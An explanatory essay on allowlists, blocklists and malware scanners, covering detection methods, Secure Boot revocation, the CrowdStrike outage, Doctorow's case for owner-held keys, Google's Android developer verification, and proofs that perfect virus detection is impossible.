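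The makers of a learned classifier collect files they know to be harmful or harmless, and a learning algorithm finds combinations of features that separate the two groups. The classifier that Li and colleagues built uses about 300 words from file names and folder paths, and close to 1,000 other features. These include the Windows functions a program calls and how random each part of the file looks, since packed code looks more random than ordinary code. The classifier can recognise a harmful file nobody has seen before, but its makers have to decide how suspicious a file must be before the scanner stops it.

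Finally, the scanner can look up a file's reputation on servers run by the scanner's maker. If thousands of computers have had a file for months and no scanner has flagged it, it is probably harmless. In *Guilt by Association*, Tamersoy, Roundy and Chau extended this idea with Aesop, a system that assesses an unknown file by the files it usually appears with. Their data came from Norton users who had agreed to share partial lists of the files on their machines.

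| Method | What the scanner must be able to see | What it sends to its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hash | The whole file | Nothing if the list is on the computer, otherwise the hash |
| Byte patterns | The whole file, unpacked if necessary | Nothing is necessary, though many products report a match |
| Behaviour rules | What every running program does with files, other programs and the network | Nothing is necessary, but products for companies often send a record of events |
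| Trial run | The file, and everything it does during the trial | Nothing for an emulator on the computer, a copy of the file for the maker's sandbox |
| Learned classifier | The file's contents, and often its name and folder | Nothing to judge a file, but the maker needs sample files for training |
| Reputation | Which files are on the computer | The hash, often with the file's name, its folder and an identifier for the computer |

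A scanner that uses all six methods can read nearly everything on the computer, and its maker learns a lot about what customers run. Li and colleagues say that companies have traditionally collected little beyond names, anonymised folder paths, hashes and machine identifiers, partly because collecting more would be expensive and could become a serious privacy problem. But a company that collects less has less evidence about new files. Even a scanner with access to everything would make mistakes, since there are proofs that no program can correctly classify all others.

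### Files that exist on only one computer

Reputation works best for popular files, but most program files are rare. Li and colleagues studied billions of program files from 100 million computers whose owners took part in Norton's data-sharing programme. They counted two files as different if their hashes differed, and called a file a singleton if it appeared on exactly one computer. In 2015 about 89% of program files were singletons, up from 81% in 2012. The share was higher, about 94%, at the time a scanner had to judge each file, because some files that later spread had so far appeared only once.

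Malware accounts for some singletons, which are files found on only one computer. Among known malware files, the share of singletons rose from 75% in 2012 to 86% in 2015. But harmless singletons outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1, and most of them have ordinary explanations. Microsoft's .NET distributes programs in an intermediate form and finishes translating them on the user's machine to suit its processor, so the resulting file is usually unique. Other programs have a serial number or licence key inside the file. Some website software creates a new program file for every page. An interrupted download leaves a partial file that matches no other.

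These files are hard to handle with an allowlist of hashes, because nobody can approve a file before the computer has created it. The administrator can instead make the program that creates them a trusted updater, though this carries a risk. The problem affects some computers much more than others. Nearly 40% of the computers had few or no singletons, and more than 94% had fewer than 100. Software for programmers was a strong sign that a computer would have many, while software for managing virtual desktops was a strong sign that it would have none. These findings fit the advice of Sedgewick and colleagues to use allowlists on tightly managed machines.

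Scanners have trouble with singletons too. Waiting to see what a singleton does on other machines rarely helps, because it usually isn't on any others. Rarity isn't a reliable sign of malware either, since 80 of every 81 singletons are harmless.

Li and colleagues built a system that classifies singletons in three steps. The first step uses the software installed on a computer to predict whether that computer will produce many harmless singletons. The second compares each new file's name, folder and size with those of typical harmless singletons, and clears the files that match closely. In the third, a classifier labels the remaining files as harmless or malicious. In a test on 16 million harmless singletons and 200,000 malicious ones, the system caught 92% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the harmless ones.

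Suppose a group of computers meets 8,100 singletons in the same proportions, so that 8,000 are harmless and 100 are malicious.

| Treatment of the 8,100 files | Harmless files stopped | Malicious files let through |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse them all | 8,000 | 0 |
| Run them all | 0 | 100 |
| Run those that the system of Li and colleagues clears | 112 | 8 |

More than half of the 204 files the system stops are harmless, and a user who sees such alarms will soon learn to ignore them. But refusing every singleton stops 7,888 more harmless files to catch the last 8 malicious ones, which is worthwhile only if letting one malicious file through does about as much damage as 1,000 wrong refusals. This is probably the best numerical argument for default permit with a scanner, though it applies much better to a varied population of home computers than to a bank.

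The calculation probably makes the scanner look better than it is. Li and colleagues could test only on files already labelled with confidence, which may be easier to judge than the rest. The calculation also treats each file as a separate loss, although one program can generate thousands of singletons, and a program may fail to start because the scanner blocked one part of it.

Attackers would also adapt to the classifier. Li and colleagues simulated this by letting an attacker alter a fixed share of a file's features. They measured the chance that the classifier gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one. For their best classifier, this chance fell to 0.92 when the attacker could alter 5% of the features and to 0.88 at 10%. For a neural network that used only names and folders, it fell to 0.86 and 0.78. Attackers can easily rename a file, but fewer people may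 open it without a tempting name.

### What laboratory tests can measure

Independent laboratories such as AV-Comparatives in Austria test commercial scanners. In one common test, the laboratory installs each product on an identical PC, opens several hundred harmful links and counts how many attacks succeed. It runs a separate test with harmless files and websites to count false alarms. Well-known products usually block more than 95% of the attacks, and the best often block nearly all. The number of false alarms varies more, from a few to several dozen.

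The false alarms matter because a product can score perfectly on attacks by blocking everything. Even when false alarms are reported too, a high score is easy to misread. If a product blocks all 400 attacks in a test, its true failure rate against attacks of that kind could still be as high as 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an employer whose staff meet 10,000 such attacks a year might see 75 succeed.

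The choice of attacks is a bigger limitation. A laboratory can include only attacks it has recognised, so its tests leave out undiscovered malware and programs that an attacker has privately tuned to get past one company's scanner. Laboratory scores are useful for choosing between products, but they are a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed. They are also a poor guide to false alarms on an unusual computer, because harmless test files tend to come from widely used software.

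### Lists of bad software inside approval systems

Approval systems need blocklists too. Secure Boot, which checks the programs that start a PC, has a revocation list because approving one signer allows many programs to run. According to Debian's *SBAT.md*, one certificate generally covers a year of start-up programs. Revoking it over one faulty program would block all the others, so the list's maintainers have usually revoked individual programs by hash.

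The list has to fit into a small amount of memory on the main board, typically 32 kilobytes. In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in a program that starts many Linux systems. Blocking it added 150 hashes and 3 certificates to the list, which took up about 10 kilobytes, so three such incidents would use nearly all the space. Some older devices didn't have enough room even for this one, according to the NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025).

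BlackLotus, malware that attacks Windows PCs during start-up, caused a worse shortage. Microsoft had fixed the flaw it exploited, but an attacker with administrator rights could reinstall an old Windows boot manager whose signature was still valid. To revoke them all, Microsoft would have had to list boot managers from more than ten years. It put only a few of the oldest into the revocation list and blocked the rest through a policy that Windows boot managers enforce. Other operating systems then needed their own fix, and existing Windows start-up disks would not work on a protected PC until someone updated them. Microsoft recommended making the new hashes optional at first because they could stop some PCs with two operating systems from starting.

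An incomplete revocation list can leave computers open to attack for years. In June 2026 the CERT Coordination Center's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) named 11 old versions of shim, a small program signed by Microsoft that lets Linux start under Secure Boot. The shim project had fixed the flaws long before. But several organisations, including the board that runs Finland's school-leaving examinations, had made their own versions and not updated them, and nobody had put the old versions on the revocation list. An attacker with administrator rights could therefore use one to take over a fully updated PC before Windows started.

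Newer versions of shim support revocation by version number, so one entry can reject every version older than a given one. This saves a lot of space, but somebody still has to notice the flaw and raise the number.

Windows has a similar list for drivers, the programs that operate hardware and run inside the kernel. Because Windows requires kernel drivers to carry a proper signature, attackers look for a genuine driver with a flaw, install it and use the flaw to get into the kernel. Microsoft lists drivers with such flaws, malicious drivers, and drivers that are not malicious but get around Windows security in a way an attacker could use. The list has been on by default since the 2022 update of Windows 11.

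The main weakness of Microsoft's driver blocklist is that a faulty driver may also run somebody's printer or graphics card. Blocking it can stop the device from working and, in rare cases, crash the computer. Microsoft therefore delays some entries while manufacturers move their customers to a repaired version, and it publishes a fuller list for administrators willing to accept the risk. The standard list comes with major releases of Windows, once or twice a year, though users can get newer versions as an optional update. Until October 2022, a fault kept older versions of Windows from receiving new entries between full releases, as Microsoft acknowledged when it released the fix.

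Microsoft recommends an explicit allowlist where possible and the driver blocklist otherwise. The blocklist file begins with rules that allow everything. If an administrator leaves these rules in when merging the file with an allowlist, the merged policy could permit programs that the allowlist was meant to stop.

### When the scanner stops the computer

Many scanners run partly in the kernel, where they can watch every program and are hard for malware to switch off. A mistake there can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon scanner, and Windows computers around the world crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included many that airlines, hospitals and banks relied on.

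The update was a new set of rules that Falcon's kernel driver used to detect suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's analysis, published that August, found that the rules called for 21 pieces of input but the driver supplied only 20. When the driver tried to read the missing one, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. A fault in CrowdStrike's checking software had let the rules through. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers were by then crashing every time they started and could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

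An approval system did not prevent this, because the driver was a properly signed program and the faulty rules were in a file that it read, much as a browser reads a script. Default permit also made CrowdStrike's haste understandable. If a computer runs any program that its scanner doesn't recognise, a new attack can succeed until new rules arrive. The company tested changes to the driver more slowly and released them in stages, but it sent these rules to everyone at once.

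Microsoft has since told the security companies in its antivirus partner programme to test their updates more thoroughly and release them gradually. It has also added a feature that can deliver a repair to a Windows PC that fails to start. The largest change is a new way to build scanners that run outside the kernel, like ordinary applications. Microsoft said in June 2025 that it would begin previewing this with partners the next month. If such a scanner crashes, the rest of the computer should keep running. But the scanner receives only the information that Windows provides, and malware that gets into the kernel may be able to hide from it or shut it down.

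## The case that the owner should hold the list

People who favour approval and people who favour scanning disagree about what should happen to an unknown program, but on phones and home computers both usually leave the decision to a company, such as Apple or the maker of a scanner. A third group thinks the owner should decide. The owner could choose an allowlist, a scanner or neither, and nobody else would be able to impose one or stop the owner from changing it. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner for digital rights, made the best-known case for this view in two talks in 2011 and 2012.

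### A computer that runs every program but one

*The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011) begins by arguing that legislators have learned they can remove a feature from a complicated machine without ruining it. A ban on hands-free phones in cars, for example, is fairly easy to accept because a car still works without one. A demand to redesign the wheel so that bank robbers can't drive away would be harder to accept, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers.

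Doctorow thinks this rule of thumb misleads them about computers. A spreadsheet looks like a feature, so a computer that can't run spreadsheets sounds as reasonable as a car without a phone. But a computer is general in the way a wheel is, and nobody can take out its ability to run one program and leave the rest alone. Together with his second talk, *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing* (2012), the argument has five premises:

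1. Nobody knows how to build a computer that can run every program except the one somebody wants to ban.
2. The nearest thing anyone can build is a fully capable computer with added software that watches its owner and overrules the owner's choices.
3. The maker has to hide this software from the owner or protect it against the owner, who could otherwise switch it off.
4. Hiding or protecting it makes the computer less secure, because owners can no longer be sure what their machines are doing, and an attacker who takes over the software can act without their knowledge.
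5. Experts will defeat it anyway and pass their method on to everyone else.

He concluded that such bans make computers more dangerous without stopping the banned programs. He expected people worried about self-driving cars and machines that print organisms to demand controls, and he admitted that some future programs would frighten him too.

The first premise follows from Turing's account of the computer, in which nothing in the hardware distinguishes a payroll program from a virus. The third premise depends on who the opponent is. An owner has the machine at home and plenty of time to take it apart, so a maker that wants to overrule the owner has to plan for the owner to attack its controls. This is why Sony hid the copy-protection software it put on music CDs.

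Doctorow's March 2012 magazine column, *What's Inside the Box*, supports the fourth premise with the case of Carrier IQ, a company whose software could read a phone's location, files and text messages. Phone networks had secretly installed it on an estimated 150 million handsets, including both iPhones and Android phones. A researcher, Trevor Eckhart, found it first on Android, where people had many tools for looking inside the system, and others then knew to look for it on iPhones. The case shows that owners who can inspect their devices may find something the approver missed. It doesn't show that open phones are safer overall, because it is only one case and Carrier IQ got onto open phones too.

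Doctorow's evidence for the fifth premise comes from copyright, where the premise is strongest. Once one expert removes the protection from a film, everyone else can copy it without breaking anything. Defeating the program check on one phone doesn't put a forbidden program on any other. The method may spread, but each owner has to choose to apply it. A bank that puts an allowlist on its own computers wants the check to work, so the premise is little help in predicting whether the allowlist will keep out thieves.

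Doctorow objects to both blocklists and allowlists whenever someone other than the owner controls them. His examples involve blocklists, where a computer runs everything except a banned program, but he makes the same complaint about allowlisting in "appliances", computers sold to do one job, such as play a particular company's games. He calls an appliance "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box". The hardware could still run any program, but the maker uses some mixture of rootkits (software that hides itself and other programs from the operating system's own reports), spyware and code signing to keep the owner from seeing what is running, ending it, or installing something else.

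### The same check with different keys

By 2012 Doctorow was also speaking warmly of the technology that makes such control possible. Most computers of the time had a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a security chip that holds cryptographic keys and shows visible signs of tampering if anyone tries to remove it. He describes a chain of trust that starts with this chip checking the boot loader. (In practice, a PC's firmware usually does that check, and the TPM records what has loaded.)

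He distinguishes two ways of using this chain. In "lockdown", the chip comes with a set of approved keys and will not run a boot loader without a matching signature. Since the boot loader determines which operating system starts, whoever chose the keys controls the computer. In "certainty", the owner chooses the keys. The chip reports who signed each boot loader it finds, or that the signer is unknown, and the owner decides whether to run it. An owner might trust only a civil liberties group and the makers of the free operating system Ubuntu.

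The cryptography is the same whether the owner or the manufacturer controls the keys. Microsoft's hardware rules for Windows 8, released in 2012, included something close to each arrangement. They required makers of ordinary PCs to let a person sitting at the machine change Secure Boot's keys, but forbade makers of tablets with ARM processors to allow it. An owner could therefore make a PC trust a home-made operating system, but could not do the same with an ARM tablet.

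Doctorow did not think Android of that period was good enough either. An owner could tick a box and run any code, but the phone could not confirm before starting up that the code was what the owner believed it to be. He called this freedom without certainty. He wants owners to have an allowlist, or at least the information to apply one, so he is closer to Ranum than his attack on code signing suggests.

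Owner-held keys answer the third and fourth premises, because nothing on the computer then has to be hidden from its owner. They also create a new risk, that the owner will trust the wrong key. A criminal who can persuade someone to install a program may also be able to persuade them to trust a key, and the computer will then run everything signed with it. Doctorow suggests that the owner, when first using the computer, set a strong password that is required to change the list of trusted keys. The password stops a thief or malware from changing the list, but it doesn't protect an owner who enters it at the request of a caller claiming to be from the bank.

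### People who use computers they don't own

An owner's control can be bad for whoever is using the computer. Employees work on their employer's laptops, children use machines their parents bought, and drivers rent cars that can record where they go. In his second talk, Doctorow said this conflict would remain even if owners won their fight with manufacturers and governments. His earlier column laid out four possible rules, depending on whether the user or the owner has the final say and whether that person can control the software or only know what is running.

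| Rule | In an internet café | With a cochlear implant |
|---|---|---|
| Users know | Customers can tell whether anything is recording their typing, but can't install programs | The wearer knows what is running, but can't switch to a rival's better software |
| Owners know | The café can record customers' typing, and they can't tell | A leasing company or a parent can interfere with what the wearer hears |
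| Owners control | The café can also add spying software that the manufacturer doesn't offer | An adult who owns the implant chooses its software, and parents choose for a child |
| Users control | The café and its customers can't spy on each other | Every wearer chooses, including children and people who lease |

Doctorow prefers the last rule but reports that most experts favour the third. He attributes this to the strong influence of property rights on people's thinking. His practical argument for giving users more say is that people close to a job often know things about it that their managers don't. Workers smuggled early personal computers and spreadsheets into offices against the wishes of the computing department, and the machines later made those companies a great deal of money.

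He also sketched how a café's computer could keep a customer's keystrokes private while protecting the café's own system. The customer presses a few keys, and a small trusted boot loader suspends and encrypts the café's operating system. The customer then starts another system from a memory stick. When the customer leaves, the boot loader deletes the working files and restores the café's system unchanged.

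This would work less well in a bank. A cashier could start an unapproved system on the bank's computer, which the allowlist is meant to prevent. Doctorow answers that an employer can tell its staff which programs they must not run, and that if computers accurately report what they are running, staff can see whether they are complying. That may be enough for careful staff who understand the reports, but many attacks work by deceiving people who intend to obey the rules.

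Doctorow admitted that he had no solution to some of these conflicts. A company that can remotely repossess artificial legs may be willing to lease them to a poor person it might otherwise refuse. But the same capability would let a criminal or a secret police force take control of the wearer's legs. His closest real example was a robotic car park in Hoboken, New Jersey. Its software locked in 2006 during a dispute over a licence fee, trapping the cars inside. The garage's owners paid, although they maintained that they owed nothing.

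### Aircraft, power stations and the word "spyware"

Bad software on a laptop mostly harms the laptop's owner, although an infected laptop can attack others. Bad software in a car can also hurt other people on the road. Doctorow still opposes a lock that would let a self-driving car run only government-certified software. He expects people who want to cause harm to get round the lock, and he thinks a car is unsafe if its design assumes every other car will drive safely. He also worries that a government that certifies car software will want to certify the software on computers connected to the internet.

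He is less sure about aircraft and nuclear power stations, which he calls "a much trickier one". Their regulators will want sole control of the signing keys. He still dislikes the precedent, but he allows that these industries already face so many unannounced inspections and reporting duties that one more layer of control might not spread to the rest of life. If he accepts the lock on an aircraft, it is because the machines are few and inspectors already watch their operators closely, and he doesn't claim that it works differently from the lock on a phone.

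EFF-Austin, a digital-rights group that once had Doctorow as a director, goes further in its reply to him, *Not a war on computing*. The reply argues that designers must use code signing and other security tools in cars, aircraft and other machines on which lives depend. It also argues that they should stop building such machines on ordinary operating systems and develop hardened ones. As a warning, it cites Siemens and Iran, a reference to Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges through Siemens control equipment. Stuxnet also shows a limit of code signing, because its drivers carried valid signatures made with stolen keys.

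This reply shows that signing has ordinary engineering uses, but it doesn't settle who should hold the keys. An airline could in principle choose which signers its aircraft trust. The reason for giving that choice to a regulator is that a bad one would harm passengers and people on the ground. Doctorow acknowledges that under his preferred rule, which lets users control the software in their cars, a government can't rely on regulation to ensure that the brakes work or that emissions stay within limits. A phone that runs an unapproved game creates no comparable danger, so an argument for locked aircraft doesn't apply to phones.

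In his first talk, Doctorow described a computer with spyware as one that follows rules set by outsiders, without its user's knowledge and against its owner's wishes. An iPhone's signature check goes against its owner's wishes when the owner wants to run something Apple has refused. But the check isn't secret, because Apple publishes documents explaining it, and a buyer can read them before paying. The check also doesn't need to collect any information, since the phone can compare a signature with a public key without sending the result to anyone.

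Signature checks also depend much less on secrecy than copy protection does. A program that plays protected films has to contain the key that unlocks them, so an owner who finds the key can unlock the films without the program. A phone that checks signatures needs only the public key, which isn't secret. Someone who knows exactly how the check works still has to find a flaw in it or steal the signer's private key to get past it. The third premise therefore holds in a weaker form for signature checks, because the maker must protect the check against the owner but doesn't have to hide how it works.

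"Spyware" is the wrong name for a signature check that its maker openly declares. Doctorow's later word, "lockdown", is much better, but his complaint still applies. Nintendo's 3DS, a games console he mentioned in 2011, checked whether anyone had altered its built-in software and permanently disabled itself if they had. Even an owner who knew about the check in advance couldn't repair or adapt the console without risking its destruction.

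### Google's register of Android developers

For most of Android's history, an owner could sideload an app, meaning install it from outside an official store, after accepting a warning. In 2025 Google announced that app developers would have to register their identities, wherever they distributed their apps. The plan applies to certified devices, which come with Google's own services. F-Droid, which catalogues free and open-source apps, puts these at more than 95% of Android devices outside China, according to The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026).

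A developer who wants full distribution rights must pay $25 and prove their identity. An organisation also needs a business identification number, which can take up to 28 days to obtain. According to the campaign group Keep Android Open, registration also requires accepting Google's terms, supplying evidence of the private signing key, and listing every app's identifier, the unique name by which Android recognises it. Google then has a record linking each identifier to a known person or company. When someone tries to install an app, a system service on the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered it. If not, the ordinary installation fails.

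The result is an allowlist of developers. Google's *Understanding Android developer verification* compares it to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search, because Google confirms who the developer is but doesn't review the app. The main aim is to stop repeat offenders, who can otherwise return under another name the day after Google takes down their app. With registration, they need a new identity each time. A criminal can still succeed on a first offence or by paying somebody else to register.

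Students and hobbyists can open a free limited account without showing government identification. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has raised the number of devices such an account can reach from 20 to 50. Fifty devices are enough for a school class or a family and too few for mass fraud, though they might be enough for someone who wants to spy on a handful of people. An app that becomes popular will soon exceed the limit.

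Owners can also turn the requirement off, but they have to wait a day. Simons (2026) lists the steps in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*. The owner opens the phone's developer options and switches on the setting that allows apps from unverified developers. The owner then unlocks the phone again to prove their identity, confirms that nobody is pressuring them, and restarts the phone. After 24 hours, the owner can return to the setting and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

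The delay is meant to stop a kind of fraud in which a caller frightens someone into installing a harmful app during the call. Restarting the phone ends the call, and a day gives the victim time to think or ask a relative. This is a sensible answer to the weakness in owner-held keys, since the owner keeps the final decision but can't make it in a panic. Some criminals will call back the next day. Keverenge (2026) points out in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that programmers can avoid the wait by installing apps from a computer with Android Debug Bridge, a developers' tool.

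By Doctorow's distinction, this is lockdown by default, though the owner can turn it off. It falls short of certainty because the owner has only one switch, which either limits the phone to Google's list or lets in every unverified developer. An owner who trusts F-Droid's judgement can't tell the phone to accept apps that F-Droid has signed and refuse all other unregistered ones. Companies have more freedom, because Google doesn't require registration for apps that an organisation distributes through its own store to the phones it manages. Google accepts that the organisation's administrators have vetted those apps.

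### What began on 30 September

Google kept to its date but reduced what the first phase covered. It originally planned to require a verified developer for any app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand from September 2026. In March, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) gave 30 September as the date and still described the requirement in general terms. By June, Google (2026) had limited the first phase to installations from seven stores: its own and those of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Vivo and Transsion. Keverenge and Pogorelec both report that the check began for those stores in all four countries on 30 September. Google plans to start the worldwide rollout with the same stores in January 2027 and extend it to every source of apps over several months.

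The smaller first phase makes it hard to judge whether the policy works. Google's main evidence is that malware is 90 times more prevalent in sideloaded sources than on Google Play, according to its March announcement, as reported by the programming news site daily.dev. But the first phase covers established stores, so it leaves out most of those sources. The figure is also Google's own, and developer registration isn't the only difference between the sources it compares. Google examines apps before it admits them to Play, and registration doesn't extend that examination to apps distributed elsewhere, so some of the gap would probably remain even if every sideloaded app had a registered developer.

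The results Google announced in November cover registration, not fraud. Developers had registered millions of apps since March, and these accounted for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. This suggests that most owners will never notice the check. We can infer less about small developers, because a few very popular apps make up a large share of installs. Out of a billion installs, almost 10 million could still be of unregistered apps.

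### F-Droid's objections

F-Droid's volunteers inspect an app's published source code for advertising and tracking, then build the app from that code. They usually sign the result with F-Droid's own key, so users know it was built from the published code. In some ways this approval process is stricter than Google's register, because a person examines the program.

A register of developers fits badly with app catalogues like F-Droid. In September 2025 F-Droid explained that it can't compel its apps' developers, many of them volunteers, to register with Google. It won't register the apps itself either, because claiming their identifiers would in effect take exclusive distribution rights away from those developers. It predicted that the registration requirement would end F-Droid and similar catalogues in their present form.

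That has not happened so far, but the first phase doesn't cover F-Droid, so the prediction is still untested. Six days before the check began, F-Droid announced version 2.0 of its app, its largest update in ten years according to Mehta (2026) in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*. Google has published a guide to registering apps from open-source catalogues, but it helps only developers who are willing to register. The developers of NewPipe, a popular app for watching YouTube without advertisements, have refused and are telling users how to get through the 24-hour wait, according to Mehta (2026) in *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown*.

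F-Droid also doubts that the requirement will do much good. heise's *F-Droid*, a German news report on the dispute, gives two of the project's reasons: people have repeatedly found malware in Google's own store, and Android's existing scanner, Play Protect, can already remove harmful apps. The first reason is fair, since a known developer can still publish malware. The second is weaker, because a scanner has to recognise each new version of a harmful app, while registration is meant to slow down the person producing them.

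Some of the campaign's language goes too far. F-Droid's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Sideloading* argued in October 2025 that the requirement effectively ends people's ability to choose what runs on their own devices. The fear was reasonable because Google had not yet described the 24-hour procedure, but an owner who completes that procedure gets the choice back. In July 2026 F-Droid called the checking service "a virus", in a post quoted by the news aggregator Feedbagel. Virus writers usually conceal their software, but Google had announced the service months earlier and lists it by name in the phone's settings.

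Keep Android Open argues more convincingly that Google changed the terms after the sale. People bought their phones understanding that they could install what they liked. The new requirement applies to devices running versions as old as Android 7, which came out in 2016, and Google has been installing the checking service automatically. iPhone buyers at least knew about the restrictions when they chose their phones. In an *Android Authority* poll this year, 82% of respondents called Google's approach overkill or said it made Android less open. Readers of an Android enthusiasts' website are hardly typical phone owners, but they are the people most likely to have bought an Android phone for the freedom to install what they like.

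### When a government wants an app removed

Doctorow warned in 2011 that repressive governments could withhold signatures from any operating system that didn't help them spy. Governments have since found it simpler to pressure app stores. Before Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, allies of Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned opposition leader, released an app that named the candidate with the best chance of beating the ruling party in each district. Apple and Google removed it from their Russian stores on 17 September, the first of three days of voting. *The New York Times* reported that the authorities had threatened to prosecute the companies' employees in Russia and had named specific people at Google.

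Both companies gave in, so Google's store was no safer than Apple's. But Android owners could still install a copy of the app from elsewhere, while iPhone owners who hadn't already downloaded it had no ordinary way to get it.

Once Google's check covers every source, a government could also ask Google to cancel a developer's registration, and ordinary installation of that developer's apps would then fail wherever they came from. Owners could still switch the requirement off, but only after a 24-hour delay, which is a serious obstacle in an election that lasts three days. Google will also know the names of many developers who previously distributed their apps without telling it who they were. Google promises to handle government requests for information as rigorously as before, but those developers would be safer if it didn't have their names.

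Owner-held keys would make this kind of pressure less effective, because no single company could refuse an app for everybody, but they would not always be enough. Doctorow pointed out that if the first person to switch on a computer chooses its trusted keys, a government can have its customs officers switch on every imported machine first. The features that reveal tampering would then work against the owner, since a police officer could see at a glance that someone had changed the keys.

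## Whether forbidden programs can be recognised at all

Whoever keeps a list has to decide which programs belong on it. This is easy for an exact copy of a file that somebody has already examined, because a computer can compare the two hashes. It is much harder for a new program, because someone has to work out from its instructions what it will do. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. People can easily read too much into these proofs, which apply to approving programs as well as to scanning for forbidden ones.

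### A program that asks the detector and does the opposite

The best-known proof is about viruses. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Such a program need not do any damage. Cohen described one that would ask the user's permission and then compress each program it infected, to save disk space.

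Suppose somebody has written a perfect detector, D. It accepts any program, always finishes, and answers yes if the program is a virus and no if it isn't. D is itself a program, so an attacker can put a copy of it inside another program, which Cohen called the contradictory virus. The contradictory virus works like this:

1. It runs D on its own file.
2. If D answers yes, it infects nothing and goes on to some harmless task.
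3. If D answers no, it infects another program.

If D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus and D is wrong. If D classifies it as clean, it infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again. A perfect detector therefore can't exist.

The argument doesn't depend on how D works. D's maker could correct its answer for this particular program, but the corrected detector is a new program, and an attacker can build a new contradictory virus around it. Cohen used the same argument to show that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of a virus do the same thing, which makes it hard to ban a program together with all its disguised copies.

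### Which bans the proofs cover

In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) reaches Cohen's conclusion with a different argument. He starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

A perfect virus detector is impossible because it would also solve the halting problem, which means deciding whether any given program P finishes or runs forever. To show this, one can first change P so that whatever it writes to a file goes into a temporary copy, which the computer later throws away. P still finishes or runs forever, as before, but it can no longer infect anything. One then adds an instruction at the end that infects a real file, so the combined program infects a file only if P finishes.

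A similar argument would work if the added instruction did something else, such as send the user's passwords to a stranger or play a tune. H. G. Rice published the general result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program computes, meaning its results for each possible input. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

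These proofs therefore apply to bans on what a program does, but not to bans on exact files. They also don't apply to some bans on behaviour that cover only a fixed number of steps. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives an example.

| What the ban forbids | Can a procedure decide this for every program? |
|---|---|
| A file with a particular hash | Yes, by computing the hash |
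| A file that contains a particular sequence of bytes | Yes, by searching the file |
| A program that can run for more than 100 steps | Yes, by trying every input it could read in that time |
| A program that can run forever | No |
| A program that can infect another program | No |

Even when a check for forbidden programs is possible in principle, it may not be practical. A program can read at most 100 symbols in 100 steps, but if each symbol is a 0 or a 1, the check could have to try 2^100 inputs, or about 10^30.

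People usually want to ban a program because of what it does, but the bans a computer can check quickly and exactly are based on the file itself.

### Viruses that remain hard to detect after capture

Cohen's proof leaves open the possibility that each known virus has its own reliable detector. His simplest example of a virus put the line "1234567" at the start of each infected file, so a check for that line would catch it. An attacker could evade that check by changing the line to "123456", and the defender would then have to write another.

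Chess and White (2000) showed in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* that some viruses have no such detector. Their virus, W, contains a small test routine, which W runs on itself. If the routine returns yes, W stops. Otherwise, W makes a copy of itself in which a random program replaces the routine. The original routine always returns no, so W spreads.

Any program can be the routine in a copy of W, including any detector written to catch W. The copy that contains this detector runs it to check whether the copy itself is W, then does the opposite of what the result implies, so the detector is wrong about that copy. Cohen had shown that every detector fails on some virus. Chess and White showed that a single virus can defeat every detector, even if researchers have a sample and understand it completely. This remains true even if mistaking some other virus for W doesn't count as an error.

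Chess and White thought the practical effect was small. W would hardly spread, since most random programs are nonsense. Nobody would complain if a scanner also flagged a harmless program that looked just like W, because no such program is likely to be on anyone's computer. They saw no reason a scanner couldn't detect W well enough for practical purposes. They thought Cohen's result was mainly useful for letting researchers dismiss any claim to detect "all possible viruses known and unknown" without studying it in detail.

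Reliable detection can take far too long even for a known virus of limited length. Diomidis Spinellis showed this with a virus that carries a logical formula, a counter and a mark that starts as "false". Each new copy tries the next combination of true and false values in the formula. If a combination makes the formula true, the mark changes to "true" and stays that way in all later copies.

For the formula "(x or y) and not x", the virus tries both values false, then only x true, then only y true, then both true. The third combination works, so the last copy carries the mark "true". Trying every combination for a formula with N variables takes 2^N copies.

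A file that looks like the last copy, with the mark "true", descends from the original virus only if some combination makes the formula true. A fast and reliable detector would therefore give a fast method for finding out whether any given formula of this kind can be true. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge number of other problems that have long lacked one.

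An approximate detector avoids the difficulty again. It can flag every file that has the general form of this virus, whatever the formula and the mark, and needs only the time it takes to read each one. It will wrongly flag some files that the virus could never have produced, but Spinellis thought users would tolerate that.

He was more concerned about viruses that change so much between copies that only very short patterns stay the same. An 18-gigabyte disk full of music, he warned, is likely to contain any 4-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns, so each would appear about four times by chance if the data were random. A scanner relying on such short patterns would constantly raise false alarms. This is a more serious practical problem than the contradictory virus because it affects files people actually have.

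### What a detector can still do

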